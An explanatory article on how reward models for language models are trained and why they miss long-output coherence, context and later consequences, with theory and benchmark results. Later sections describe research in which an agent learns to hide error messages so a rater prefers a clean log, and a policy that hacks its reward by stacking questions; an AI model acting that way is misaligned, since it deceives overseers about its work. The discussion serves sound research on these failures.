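# Why reward models miss long-term and contextual quality in language model outputs

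## How reward models are trained, and what their comparisons leave out

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Among several responses to a request, the reward model should give the highest score to the one that a judge, either a person or another AI system, would prefer. Developers use the scores to train a language model to write higher-scoring responses, or to choose among responses it has already written. They use reward models mainly for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as the clarity of an explanation or the tone of a condolence letter.

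For most of the judgments used to train a reward model, a rater reads one request and two replies, picks a reply, and moves on to the next pair. Reward models may therefore be poor at measuring quality that shows only across a long text, in a particular context, or after the conversation is over. Whether they are depends partly on the details of training.

### From comparisons to scores

A preference comparison is one training example. It consists of a prompt (the text that the language model has to answer), two responses, and a label that records which response the rater preferred. Some raters also mark how strongly they prefer it. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale for this, but developers usually reduce the rating to "chosen" and "rejected". Lambert warns that the chosen response need not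 be correct, because the rater only judged it better than the other response, and both may have been wrong.

To turn labels into scores, most developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a single hidden strength, and that raters' choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

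P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Say the network gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that the rater picks A. Training then adjusts the network to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over all the comparisons:

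L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the rater picked A, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20, and the scores barely change. If the rater picked B, the loss is about 1.70, and training corrects the gap between the scores by about four and a half times as much.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. As Lambert points out, adding ten to both scores leaves every prediction the same, so a score of 2.0 means nothing on its own. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the loss never compares responses from different situations.

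In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things that one number compresses, along with the rater's culture and the interface the rater used. People's preferences also drift over time and shift with the framing of the question, which is a problem for a method that collects a label once and trains on it later.

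The network is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top, which converts the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number. This is a classifier reward model, often called "discriminative" in the literature. For a generative reward model, or LLM judge, the developer gives a language model grading instructions, the prompt and one or more responses, and the model generates text that contains a verdict or a grade. *RRC* (2026) treats these as the two mainstream designs.

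Neither design has consistently outperformed the other. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than a hundred reward models, mostly on picking the one good response out of four, where random guessing gets 25%. The top classifier averaged 84.1 out of 100, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, averaged 79.5. On the mathematics questions, however, Gemini scored 89.8 and the classifier 77.6. General-purpose language models have improved a lot since mid-2025, so the ranking is dated. But however carefully a judge reasons, its input is still limited to what the developer provides.

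### From scores to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy (the language model in training) writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. This process repeats across many prompts. In the usual formal set-up, which Lambert and Calandra (2023) describe in *The Alignment Ceiling*, the whole response counts as one action, it earns one score at the end, and no further action follows for that prompt. The horizon, meaning how far past the response the reward takes account of what happens, is therefore zero, so the user's next message has no effect on the score.

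Best-of-N uses the same scores without changing the policy. The developer samples N responses to a prompt, scores each one, and keeps the highest-scoring response. With N = 8, the developer discards seven responses, and qualities that the scores don't reflect have no effect on which seven.

RLHF relies more heavily on the score, because training can move the policy toward anything that raises it. Lambert and Calandra give the example of stock phrases, such as safety warnings, that earn more reward than their usefulness to the user justifies, so the policy learns to produce more of them. The harm is less obvious when the score doesn't reflect some quality at all. Training then puts no pressure on the policy to keep that quality while it optimizes for others.

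### Where learned rewards stand in 2026

Developers now use alternatives to learned reward models for some tasks. In mathematics and programming, a short program can often check the answer, and the result becomes the reward. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement learning used only such checks, which avoided the need to train a reward model whose noise might obscure the signal. For open-ended tasks, many developers now write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. An LLM judge marks a response against each criterion, and the marks add up to a single reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this method depends heavily on the quality of the judge. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which rubrics and automatic checks together did better than either alone.

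According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek kept simple checks for tasks that are easy to verify when it trained its V4 models. For other tasks, it replaced classifier reward models with a generative reward model guided by rubrics. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and to answer at the same time. In principle, the reward model can therefore read as much text as the policy can.

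Classifiers are still used, though. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an off-the-shelf classifier, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, in its RLHF stage. Its developers left instruction-following and agentic prompts (tasks in which the model acts through tools) out of that stage because the classifier could not reliably tell whether a response met complex constraints. They also ran the classifier on existing sets of comparisons. In the set with by far the longest responses, it gave high scores to both sides of each pair. This hints that the classifier rewards length more than it distinguishes between long responses, but high scores on both sides don't prove that it ranked the pairs wrongly.

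The move to checks and rubrics changes less for long-term and contextual quality than one might expect. A unit test cannot establish that a memoir is coherent or that advice worked out. A rubric can include both as criteria, but its judge normally grades the response before anyone has acted on it.

### What is in the data

The Skywork preference dataset is a useful example because several leading open reward models were trained on it and its makers published its composition. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled 81,973 pairs from seven public sources. The average prompt is 96 tokens long and the average response is 527, or roughly 400 English words. Their table gives an average of 2.2 "turns" per conversation, but it evidently counts the user's message and the assistant's reply separately, so the average is about 1.1 exchanges. Six of the seven sources, with 91% of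 the pairs, contain only single exchanges.

The dataset also covers subjects unevenly. About 73% of its pairs come from Magpie, a family of datasets in which language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. Half of the Magpie pairs are mathematics problems, and 1.3%, fewer than 800 pairs, are creative writing. ArmoRM, an earlier reward model, ranked all the Magpie responses, GPT-4 labelled another tenth of the dataset, and people labelled about 17%. A reward model trained on this data mostly learns to predict ArmoRM's rankings, so it will tend to miss the same aspects of quality that ArmoRM missed.

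Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, examined a revised version of the dataset because they considered it typical. They describe it as mostly single-turn pairs, plus multi-turn pairs that differ only in the final turn. A reward model can learn from these pairs which reply should come next, but not how to tell a conversation that stayed consistent throughout from one that slowly went wrong. Li and colleagues set out to fill this gap with synthetic pairs. They find the same pattern in other widely used preference datasets and attribute it to rater time, since comparing two long conversations that differ in small ways at many points takes far longer than comparing two replies.

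Lambert reports that developers collecting multi-turn data normally ask for a preference only at the last prompt. When they do ask at every turn, the conversation traditionally continues from the chosen reply, so the data cannot show whether the rejected reply would have led to a better conversation.

Length caps exclude a little more long material. Li and colleagues removed every conversation above 2,048 tokens, the most their training set-up could take, and still had about 73,000 pairs, which suggests there was little long material to lose. For the successor models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained on 26 million pairs with a cap of 16,000 tokens, or perhaps 12,000 words, which was enough for most of their samples to fit whole. A higher cap allows longer comparisons into the training data, but someone still has to make them.

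### Three things a short comparison can miss

*Long-output coherence* is the consistency of facts, plot, argument and structure across a whole long response. Suppose a policy writes a forty-page funding proposal whose staffing plan on page 5 lists three researchers, while the budget on page 31 pays for five. Each page reads well, so a rater who compares only the openings of two proposals, or one page from each, would find nothing wrong. The response contains all the evidence of the error, but a reader has to connect page 5 with page 31 to notice it.

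*Context dependence* means that the better response can change with the prompt, the documents, the history or the user. For example, a user asks which painkiller to take for a sore knee, and one reply suggests ibuprofen while the other suggests paracetamol. Ibuprofen would be a sensible answer for many people, but this user mentioned taking a blood thinner ten messages earlier. That makes ibuprofen risky and reverses which reply should be preferred. A reward model that scores replies on their general merits will judge most pairs well but get this one wrong.

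A rater's preference sometimes depends on hidden context, which is anything that affected the preference but is not among the reward model's inputs. For example, if the rater with the sore knee chose paracetamol because of a blood thinner they never mentioned, the reward model is trained on that choice without the reason for it.

*Downstream consequences* are the effects of a response after it is given, in later turns or in the user's life. For example, a student who asks for help with a problem set might get either a full worked solution or a hint and a question. The student may well prefer the solution at the time, but the hint may turn out to have helped more in an exam three weeks later. Immediate feedback is a judgment made at the end of the reply or the conversation, before the results are known. Hindsight feedback comes from someone who has seen the results, real or simulated. Nearly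 all the data described above is immediate feedback.

### Two different faults

A reward model can score the worse response higher because of a modelling fault or a feedback fault. In a modelling fault, the model mispredicts the rater's choice. For example, the rater noticed the blood thinner and chose paracetamol, but the reward model scored ibuprofen higher despite having the same conversation as input. In a feedback fault, the model predicts the rater's choice correctly, but the rater could not see what mattered, as with the student who had not yet sat the exam.

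A modelling fault requires better modelling, such as more and cleaner comparisons, a stronger network, a judge that reasons before it answers, or a fuller input if hidden context caused the fault. These changes don't help with a feedback fault, where developers need to show the rater something different or ask for the rating later.

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues tested how the information available to annotators affects a reward model. They started from a model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks and added comparisons that people had vetted under three conditions. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, the average rose by 0.4 points. When they also had notes on the type of task and what a good answer needed, it rose by 1.1. Under a full protocol, which let them use search engines and AI assistants and required them to check facts and have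 code run, it rose by 3.2. The same annotators worked under all three conditions, on different but similar batches of data. Differences between batches could account for up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may not be a real effect, but the 3.2-point gain is well above that range. What raters can find out therefore affects the reward model. However, the benchmarks focus heavily on correctness, and annotators can't use a search engine to find facts that don't exist yet, such as how the student will do in the exam.

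Modelling faults are also easier for developers to detect than feedback faults. To find them, developers hold back some comparisons from training and count how often the reward model agrees with the raters' labels. In 2023, Lambert and Calandra put the usual agreement at 60 to 75%, where guessing would get 50%. One of the 2025 Skywork models reached 77.3% on a separate benchmark of human preferences. Some of the shortfall must come from disagreement between raters, which no reward model could predict, and Lambert and Calandra called for research into how much agreement is possible. This test can't detect feedback faults, because the raters had the same limited view when labelling the test pairs as when labelling the training pairs. A reward model that always agreed with the student would score 100% and still train the policy to hand over the solution.

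## Theory: what a comparison of single replies can reveal

Raters can think ahead when they compare single replies. If a rater prefers the hint to the worked solution because the student has an exam coming, the label reflects the exam. A policy trained with a horizon of zero may therefore still learn to consider the rest of the conversation, even though it receives no reward for what happens after its reply. What a reward model can learn about the future from single replies depends on how often and how well raters think ahead.

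### A reply on its own and a reply in a conversation

Let x be the conversation so far, y a possible reply, and r(x, y) the value of that reply taken alone. Under a single-turn objective, the best reply is the one with the highest r(x, y). Under a conversational objective, it is the one with the highest

r(x, y) + γV(x′)

where x′ is the conversation once the user has answered, and V(x′) is the total reward that the policy can expect from then on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0 the two objectives are the same.

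Suppose a user writes that their laptop has become slow. The policy could send a list of common fixes, or it could ask when the trouble started. The list is worth 0.8 by itself, but most of the fixes don't apply, and the user comes back annoyed, in a state worth 0.2. The question is worth only 0.5, but the user's answer points to the cause, and that state is worth 1.0. With γ = 0.9, the totals are:

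- direct answer: 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.98
- clarifying question: 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.40

The list scores higher under the single-turn objective, but the question does under the conversational one. This holds for any γ above 0.375, so the example doesn't depend on γ being close to 1. It does depend on the policy using the user's answer. If the policy asks when the trouble started and then sends the same list anyway, it has wasted a turn, and V(x′) is much lower than 1.0.

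In some applications, r alone is nearly useless. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO* (Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that suggests messages to a business selling through a chat app. The reward is 1 when the customer does what the business hoped for, such as agreeing to buy, and 0 at every turn before that. Almost every message therefore has the same r, and only V distinguishes a good opening question from a bad one.

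### What raters may already take into account

Much of the theory of preference learning concerns games and simulated robots, where raters compare *segments*, short stretches of behaviour such as a few moves. Most researchers have assumed that raters add up the reward inside each segment and tend to prefer the larger sum. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this the partial return model and argue that it is wrong. They propose that raters instead judge *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible.

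Two clips of a car near a brick wall illustrate the difference. In the first, the car is speeding towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car avoids a likely crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards, because the car hasn't hit anything yet, while the car in the second has lost points for the scrape. Most people would still prefer the second clip.

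Let V\*(x) be the value of situation x if every choice from then on is the best one, and let Q\*(x, y) = r(x, y) + γV\*(x′) be the value of giving reply y and making the best choices afterwards. The regret of a reply is V\*(x) − Q\*(x, y). Its negative is the *advantage*, A\*(x, y), which is 0 for the best reply and below 0 for every other.

If the numbers in the laptop example already assume the best continuation, the question has an advantage of 0 and the list has an advantage of 0.98 − 1.40 = −0.42. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater who counts only the reply itself picks the list 57% of the time (σ(0.8 − 0.5)), while a rater who judges by regret picks the question 60% of the time (σ(0.42)). A reward model trained on the regret-based choices therefore learns to score the question higher.

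Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, applied this to chatbots. They call it an unexplained decision to train systems that hold long conversations, such as ChatGPT, as if γ were 0. If raters judge by regret, however, it does no harm. The learned score is then an advantage, and the best reply in every situation has an advantage of 0. A policy that always gives the best reply therefore collects 0 from any point onwards, so V is 0 everywhere, and

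A\*(x, y) + γV(x′) = A\*(x, y)

whatever γ is. Choosing the highest-scoring reply one turn at a time then gives the best policy for the whole conversation.

The score doesn't have to assume perfect play afterwards. Jiang and colleagues consider Q^π, the total reward to expect if the *current* policy carries on the conversation after the reply. They prove that if a new policy gets at least as high an average Q^π at every point, its whole conversations go at least as well too. As they acknowledge, this is a standard result in dynamic programming. What it offers developers is that ordinary single-reply training can improve whole conversations, provided that the score is right. (Jiang and colleagues propose estimating the score from how recorded conversations turned out, so they don't need raters to predict anything.)

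The training algorithm can have a horizon of zero while the raters look many turns ahead. This is the strongest objection to the claim that comparisons of single replies *must* produce short-sighted policies.

The objection is that raters may lack the foresight the regret model requires. Knox and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that the model assumes people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, and that this holds less well where people lack expertise. *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a compromise between the two models, describes the regret model's main assumption as being that evaluators know the advantage or can estimate it. In the laptop example, a rater should prefer the question only if they expect it to lead to a state worth more than about 0.53. A rater who thinks users hate being questioned, and guesses 0.4, will pick the list. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference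 Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues for the regret model but describes the same reversal, in which a rater who imagines a pessimistic continuation may prefer the worse option.

Some evidence suggests that people judge by regret, but it comes from a setting where foresight is easy. Knox and colleagues recruited people online to compare routes in a grid-shaped delivery game. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move lost a point or two. Regret predicted the participants' choices better than partial return did. The participants had been trained in the game, and every move had a predictable effect, whereas a rater who compares two replies to a stranger has to guess what the stranger will do next.

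Developers can influence how raters judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) got people to follow either preference model closely by showing them the relevant quantities or by training them. Changing only the wording of the question worked less consistently. In a follow-up, people who were trained on one task and then moved to another did not conform to one of the models, perhaps because of fatigue. Asking raters which reply will lead to the better conversation might therefore help, but it wouldn't give them any information about the user.

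A developer also cannot tell from the preference data which model the raters followed. When raters compare single replies, both models lead to the same loss and the same trained network. The learned score could be r, A\*, or a mixture that varies from rater to rater.

### What comparisons can and cannot pin down

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions a developer could not tell apart even with unlimited comparisons, assuming that raters choose according to the sum of rewards, with Bradley-Terry noise.

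If raters compare every possible stretch of behaviour, their choices determine the reward of everything that can actually happen. If they compare only complete runs from the start, some ambiguity remains, because moving reward from later steps to earlier ones can leave every comparison unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't change which policy is best. Comparing whole conversations would therefore be enough, in principle, to learn what makes a conversation go well.

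The result depends on raters being inconsistent. When two options are close in value, raters split more evenly, so the split shows how much better one option is. Perfectly consistent raters reveal only the order, which may not be enough when outcomes are uncertain. For example, a gamble might offer an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10, while a safe option is worth 0. Raters who compare the outcomes will rank the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss whether the win is worth 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the win is worth 11.

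Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this is idealised, since real datasets are finite and raters' errors won't follow the assumed formula exactly. Lambert adds that preferences between complex options can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no single score can reproduce.

For language models, the bigger problem is that the usual data are much narrower than the theorem requires. Raters never compare replies from different conversations, so the overall score level in each conversation is arbitrary. If the score measures only the reply itself, the developer needs V to plan ahead, and V depends on those levels.

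In the laptop example, suppose the conversation ends one reply after the clarifying question, and the best final reply scores 1.0. Subtracting 1 from the score of every possible final reply does not change how well the scores fit the raters' choices, because raters compared those replies only with each other. But it lowers V(x′) from 1.0 to 0 and the question's total from 1.40 to 0.5, so the list now wins with 0.98. Even unlimited comparisons of single replies therefore cannot determine whether the question or the list is better. A real network does assign particular scores, but their level from one conversation to another depends on how the network happens to generalise.

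Knox and colleagues' 2022 paper gives a more drastic case, a game in which each step towards a goal loses one point, so the best policy takes the shortest route. Adding two points to every step means that each step gains a point, so the best policy never reaches the goal. Comparisons between segments of equal length give the same results in both games. In a chatbot, the equivalent would be an arbitrary preference for prolonging conversations or cutting them short. Kim and colleagues make a related point about methods that train a policy directly on preferences. A term that depends only on the situation drops out when there is a single step, but not when further steps follow.

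So a developer can't safely get a longer horizon just by adding up a single-reply score over many turns. This approach can also fail because the policy exploits flaws in the score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training over whole conversations with simulated users. The reward model's scores kept rising, while results on a separate benchmark, MindEval, improved and then declined. The policy had learned tricks such as stacking several questions in one reply, much as it had in single-turn training.

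Scores that do reflect foresight have a different weakness, because an advantage mixes what the rater values with what the rater expects users to do. Skalse and colleagues prove that knowing only the expected value of each action can leave the underlying reward almost unconstrained wherever the environment later changes. (The proof assumes that rewards can depend on what happens next, as they do here.) For example, raters might prefer clarifying questions because they expect users to answer. If the developer then uses the policy in an email service where people rarely write back, the reward model will still favour questions. Its scores can't be used to separate the raters' values from their outdated forecast.

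### When raters disagree for reasons nobody recorded

The analysis so far assumes that all raters have the same values. In practice, a developer pools many people's choices, and hidden context, such as the unmentioned blood thinner, affects only some of those choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns from such a mixture.

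They write a rater's valuation as u(a, z), where a is the option and z is the hidden context. The reward model has to give each option one score without knowing z. They prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks the options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an option wins when raters compare it with the others. This ranking can differ from the one that one might want, which is by the average of u over all contexts. The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns points for each rival that a voter ranks below them. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of options equally likely to come up.

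Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A by 0.1 and 40% prefer reply B by 1.0, and everyone reliably picks their favourite. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model gives it the higher score, by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. But the average value of A minus that of B is

0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 1.0 = −0.34

so B is better on average. If the minority had preferred B by only 0.1, A would have been better on average, by 0.02, and every label would have been the same. This is why no cleverer algorithm can solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any method that learns from such comparisons alone, there is some population for which it gets the average wrong.

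The paper's example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Because these users are the majority, their mild preference outweighs the need of the students who depend on the grant, and the chatbot learns to leave it out. The reward model could learn to score replies differently for different students if its input included family income, but without that information it has to rank replies the same way for everyone.

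With more than two options, the Borda winner may not be the majority's favourite. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins, although three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue would win three votes to two. A reward model's ranking of two replies can therefore depend on which other replies were in the comparisons.

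Not all hidden context is harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the learned ranking normally matches the average when the hidden context is random noise, independent and of the same kind for every option. A rater's passing mood is an example. Hidden context causes problems when some options matter a great deal to a few people and slightly to everybody else.

It also matters how decisively people choose. The 60–40 example assumed that raters always pick their favourite. If each rater instead chooses with Bradley-Terry noise, those who prefer A by 0.1 are close to tossing a coin, and those who prefer B by 1.0 pick it 73% of the time. B then wins about 58% of the comparisons, and the reward model gets the order right. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) turns this into a guarantee. For values between 0 and 1, the best option's average value exceeds the Borda winner's by a factor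 of at most

((β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)))²

where β measures how decisively raters choose. At β = 1 the factor is about 1.17, so little can go wrong. At β = 10 it is about 25. These are worst cases, and a real dataset could do much better.

A rater's guess about the future is also hidden context. In the slow laptop example, suppose 60% of raters expect the clarifying question to lead to a state worth 0.4, and 40% expect a state worth 1.0. The first group values the question at 0.86 in total, less than the list's 0.98, so if every rater always picks the reply they value more, the list wins 60% of the comparisons. But the average forecast is 0.64, which gives the question a total of about 1.08. Raters who think ahead and are right on average can therefore still produce a short-sighted reward model.

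Siththaranjan and colleagues found signs of hidden context in a real dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Anthropic asked raters to choose the more helpful response in one part of the data and the more harmless one in the other, and developers often train on both parts without marking which is which. The researchers tested reward models on "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness part preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of these prompts. One trained only on the helpfulness part did so for 52.4%, and one trained on both did so for 25.1%.

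One partial remedy is to train reward models to output a range of possible scores for each response, which should be wide where raters with different aims would disagree. Ranking responses by the bottom of the range cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4% for the better of two versions. That version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, two points below the ordinary model's. A developer can tell from a wide range that something is missing from the input, but the range doesn't supply the missing fact. For the user with the sore knee, it might flag ibuprofen as risky without establishing whether the user takes a blood thinner.

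### When raters see only part of what happened

With hidden context, the rater has information that the reward model lacks. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study raters who lack information, which leads to a feedback fault, as the previous section called it. These raters see only some of what an AI system did, form a belief about the rest, and choose the option that seems better under that belief. Training then rewards the policy for how good its behaviour looks to them.

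Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this goes wrong, both relative to the policy that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy looks better to the rater, and the rater overestimates it more.
- *Overjustification*: the rater underestimates the policy less, but it actually does worse, because it spends effort on making a good impression.

In one of their examples, an agent has to install graphics software, and the rater reads only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the software, the rater has to guess whether the agent skipped the installation or tried it, failed and hid the error. A rater who isn't suspicious enough will prefer the clean log to one that shows an error, and the agent learns to hide its failures. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message. If the rater tends to assume that a missing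 message means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read.

They prove that when training leads to a policy that is not truly best, at least one of the two faults must occur. (The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, and that the truly best policy isn't also among those that look best.) The reason is simple arithmetic. On average,

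apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

The trained policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value. It must therefore have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both.

Lang and colleagues had in mind software agents that work in the background, but a rater who judges a reply before anyone has acted on it is in a similar position, because the rater can't see what happens afterwards. An example of deceptive inflation might then be a confident diet plan that nobody could follow for a month. A policy might overjustify by padding a correct answer with sources and caveats so that the rater doesn't mistake brevity for carelessness, even though the padding wastes the user's time.

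The one exception again involves foresight. If the rater knew exactly how the policy behaves and how the world responds, and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be equal on average. The rater could then give correct feedback without observing anything, though Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

A more practical idea is to model what raters believe and correct for it. In four small simulated tests, standard training never found the best policy, while a learner given an exact description of the rater's beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the learner's policy still hid error messages. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent hid them, so the learner could not tell from any amount of feedback how the rater would value the two cases separately. Nobody has an exact description of a real person's beliefs, which also limits the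 method. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) simplifies the task by describing only what the rater believes about the features that matter to them, rather than about the whole environment.

This mathematics doesn't show how large the effects are in practice. In the laptop example, the result depends on whether raters guess above or below 0.53, and nobody can derive their guesses from a theorem. The same is true of how decisively raters choose, how many of them have strong minority needs, and how suspicious they are of a clean log. Depending on these values, a reward model trained on single replies could be nearly as good as one trained on whole conversations, or it could rank the important cases backwards.

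## Benchmarks of reward models on long outputs

Researchers test how well a reward model judges long responses by giving it several responses to the same request and counting how often it scores the best one highest. Of the three properties, long-output coherence should be the easiest to test this way, because all the evidence is in the text and the test doesn't depend on later outcomes or facts about the user. But someone still has to decide which response is best, and a reader who has read 3,000 words of each may prefer one for its ideas, style or length. A reward model can therefore do well on this test without judging coherence well.

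Older benchmarks are of little use for testing reward models on long outputs because their responses are short. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average response length of 195 tokens for RewardBench, the most widely used early benchmark, and 312 for its successor, RewardBench 2.

### Building a benchmark from long responses

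*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) contains responses about ten times as long as those in RewardBench 2. The researchers took requests from existing datasets in five areas: question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing, and mathematical reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the requests for clarity, and the researchers kept those that scored above 7 out of 10. More than 15 language models then wrote responses, and the researchers discarded any under 200 tokens.

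For every area except mathematics, AI judges produced the labels:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote weighted grading criteria for each request.
2. GPT-4o scored every response against those criteria.
3. The researchers picked one response at random as "chosen" and three lower-scoring ones as "rejected".
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the chosen response with each rejected one, and the researchers kept the item only if the chosen response clearly won all three comparisons.

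For mathematics, the researchers used an automatic answer check to identify correct responses. They could not find three wrong responses for every correct one, so each mathematics item contains only one correct and one wrong response.

A reward model gets an item right if it ranks the chosen response above all the others. Random guessing would score 25% in four of the areas and 50% in mathematics, or about 32% overall. The best reward models scored about 75%, with no clear lead for either classifiers or LLM judges. The top three were a small Skywork classifier (74.9%) and two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 (74.6%) and Claude Opus 4 (74.4%).

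### Are long responses harder to judge?

Huang and colleagues conclude that reward models lag significantly on long text. The scores that they print for other benchmarks give this only weak support:

| Reward model | Long-form RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B (classifier) | 74.9 | 74.9 | – |
| GPT-4.1 (judge) | 74.6 | 72.3 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 74.4 | 76.5 | – |
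| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (classifier) | 74.4 | 76.1 | 90.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (classifier) | 72.7 | 76.5 | 95.1 |

These models do about as well on long responses as on the short ones in RewardBench 2. They score much higher only on the original RewardBench, which has an easier format. Each of its items is a pair, so guessing gets 50%. In most items of the two newer benchmarks, the chosen response has to beat three others. A model that wins 90% of its pairs would beat all three 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time if its errors were independent. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because a chosen response that scores too low can lose to several rivals at once. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, so most of the drop between RewardBench and the long-response benchmark appears without any increase in length.

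Two results fit the claim better. Huang and colleagues give Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B 71.5% on long responses and 74.5% on RewardBench 2, but Malik and colleagues' own table lists 84.1% for RewardBench 2. If the higher figure is right, this model does much worse on long text. In mathematics, INF-ORM picks the correct solution 69.9% of the time from four short responses in RewardBench 2, but only 69.2% from two long ones, even though choosing between two is much easier. Length may not be the reason, because the long items draw on olympiad problems, while those in RewardBench 2 range from middle-school to college level.

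Comparing long and short responses to the same kind of task would be more informative. Chen and colleagues did something close to this with LongJudgeBench, which combines six datasets of stories, research reports, scientific surveys, medical reviews and long chains of reasoning. The outputs average about 9,250 tokens, though one report has about 158,000, and people with relevant expertise labeled them. The researchers tested only LLM judges, not classifiers. They split each dataset into quarters by length and measured the accuracy of four strong judges on each quarter.

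Accuracy generally fell with length in three datasets. In a fourth it peaked in the second quarter, in the medical reviews it followed no clear pattern, and on creative writing some judges did better on the longer texts. Chen and colleagues conclude that "longer is worse" is not a general rule. The long and short items within a dataset also differ in content, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length, but the results suggest that the type of task matters at least as much.

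The judges were unreliable at every length. The best of 32 combinations of model and instructions was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max with reference material for comparison, which averaged 67.4%. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly about simulation in general, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

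### Planting errors in long text

Huang and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates length from content. They had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 requests at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase into one copy of each response, and a similar but true or harmless passage at the same place in another copy. The copies were otherwise identical, so a reward model could prefer the right one only by detecting the difference. The number of insertion points rose with length, from one in the shortest responses to eight in the longest, which gave 7,200 pairs.

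The tests covered one reward model of each design: GPT-4o as a judge and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 as a classifier. GPT-4o did fairly well on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally worse on longer ones. It missed errors in the middle more often than errors near the beginning or end. Earlier research had found the same pattern, known as "lost in the middle", when language models look for information in long inputs. The classifier handled longer responses better, but its accuracy depended strongly on the error's position and was highest for errors near the end.

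Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier shows this pattern because the two texts in a training pair begin with the same prompt, so they usually differ towards the end. A classifier trained on such pairs might learn to concentrate on the later part. They did not test this explanation, which would have required varying *where* the training pairs differed. Their next experiment varied the length of the training responses, which made little difference to classifiers, while generative reward models did better after training on longer ones. Another possible explanation is that the last token's internal state, which determines a classifier's score, reflects recent text more strongly.

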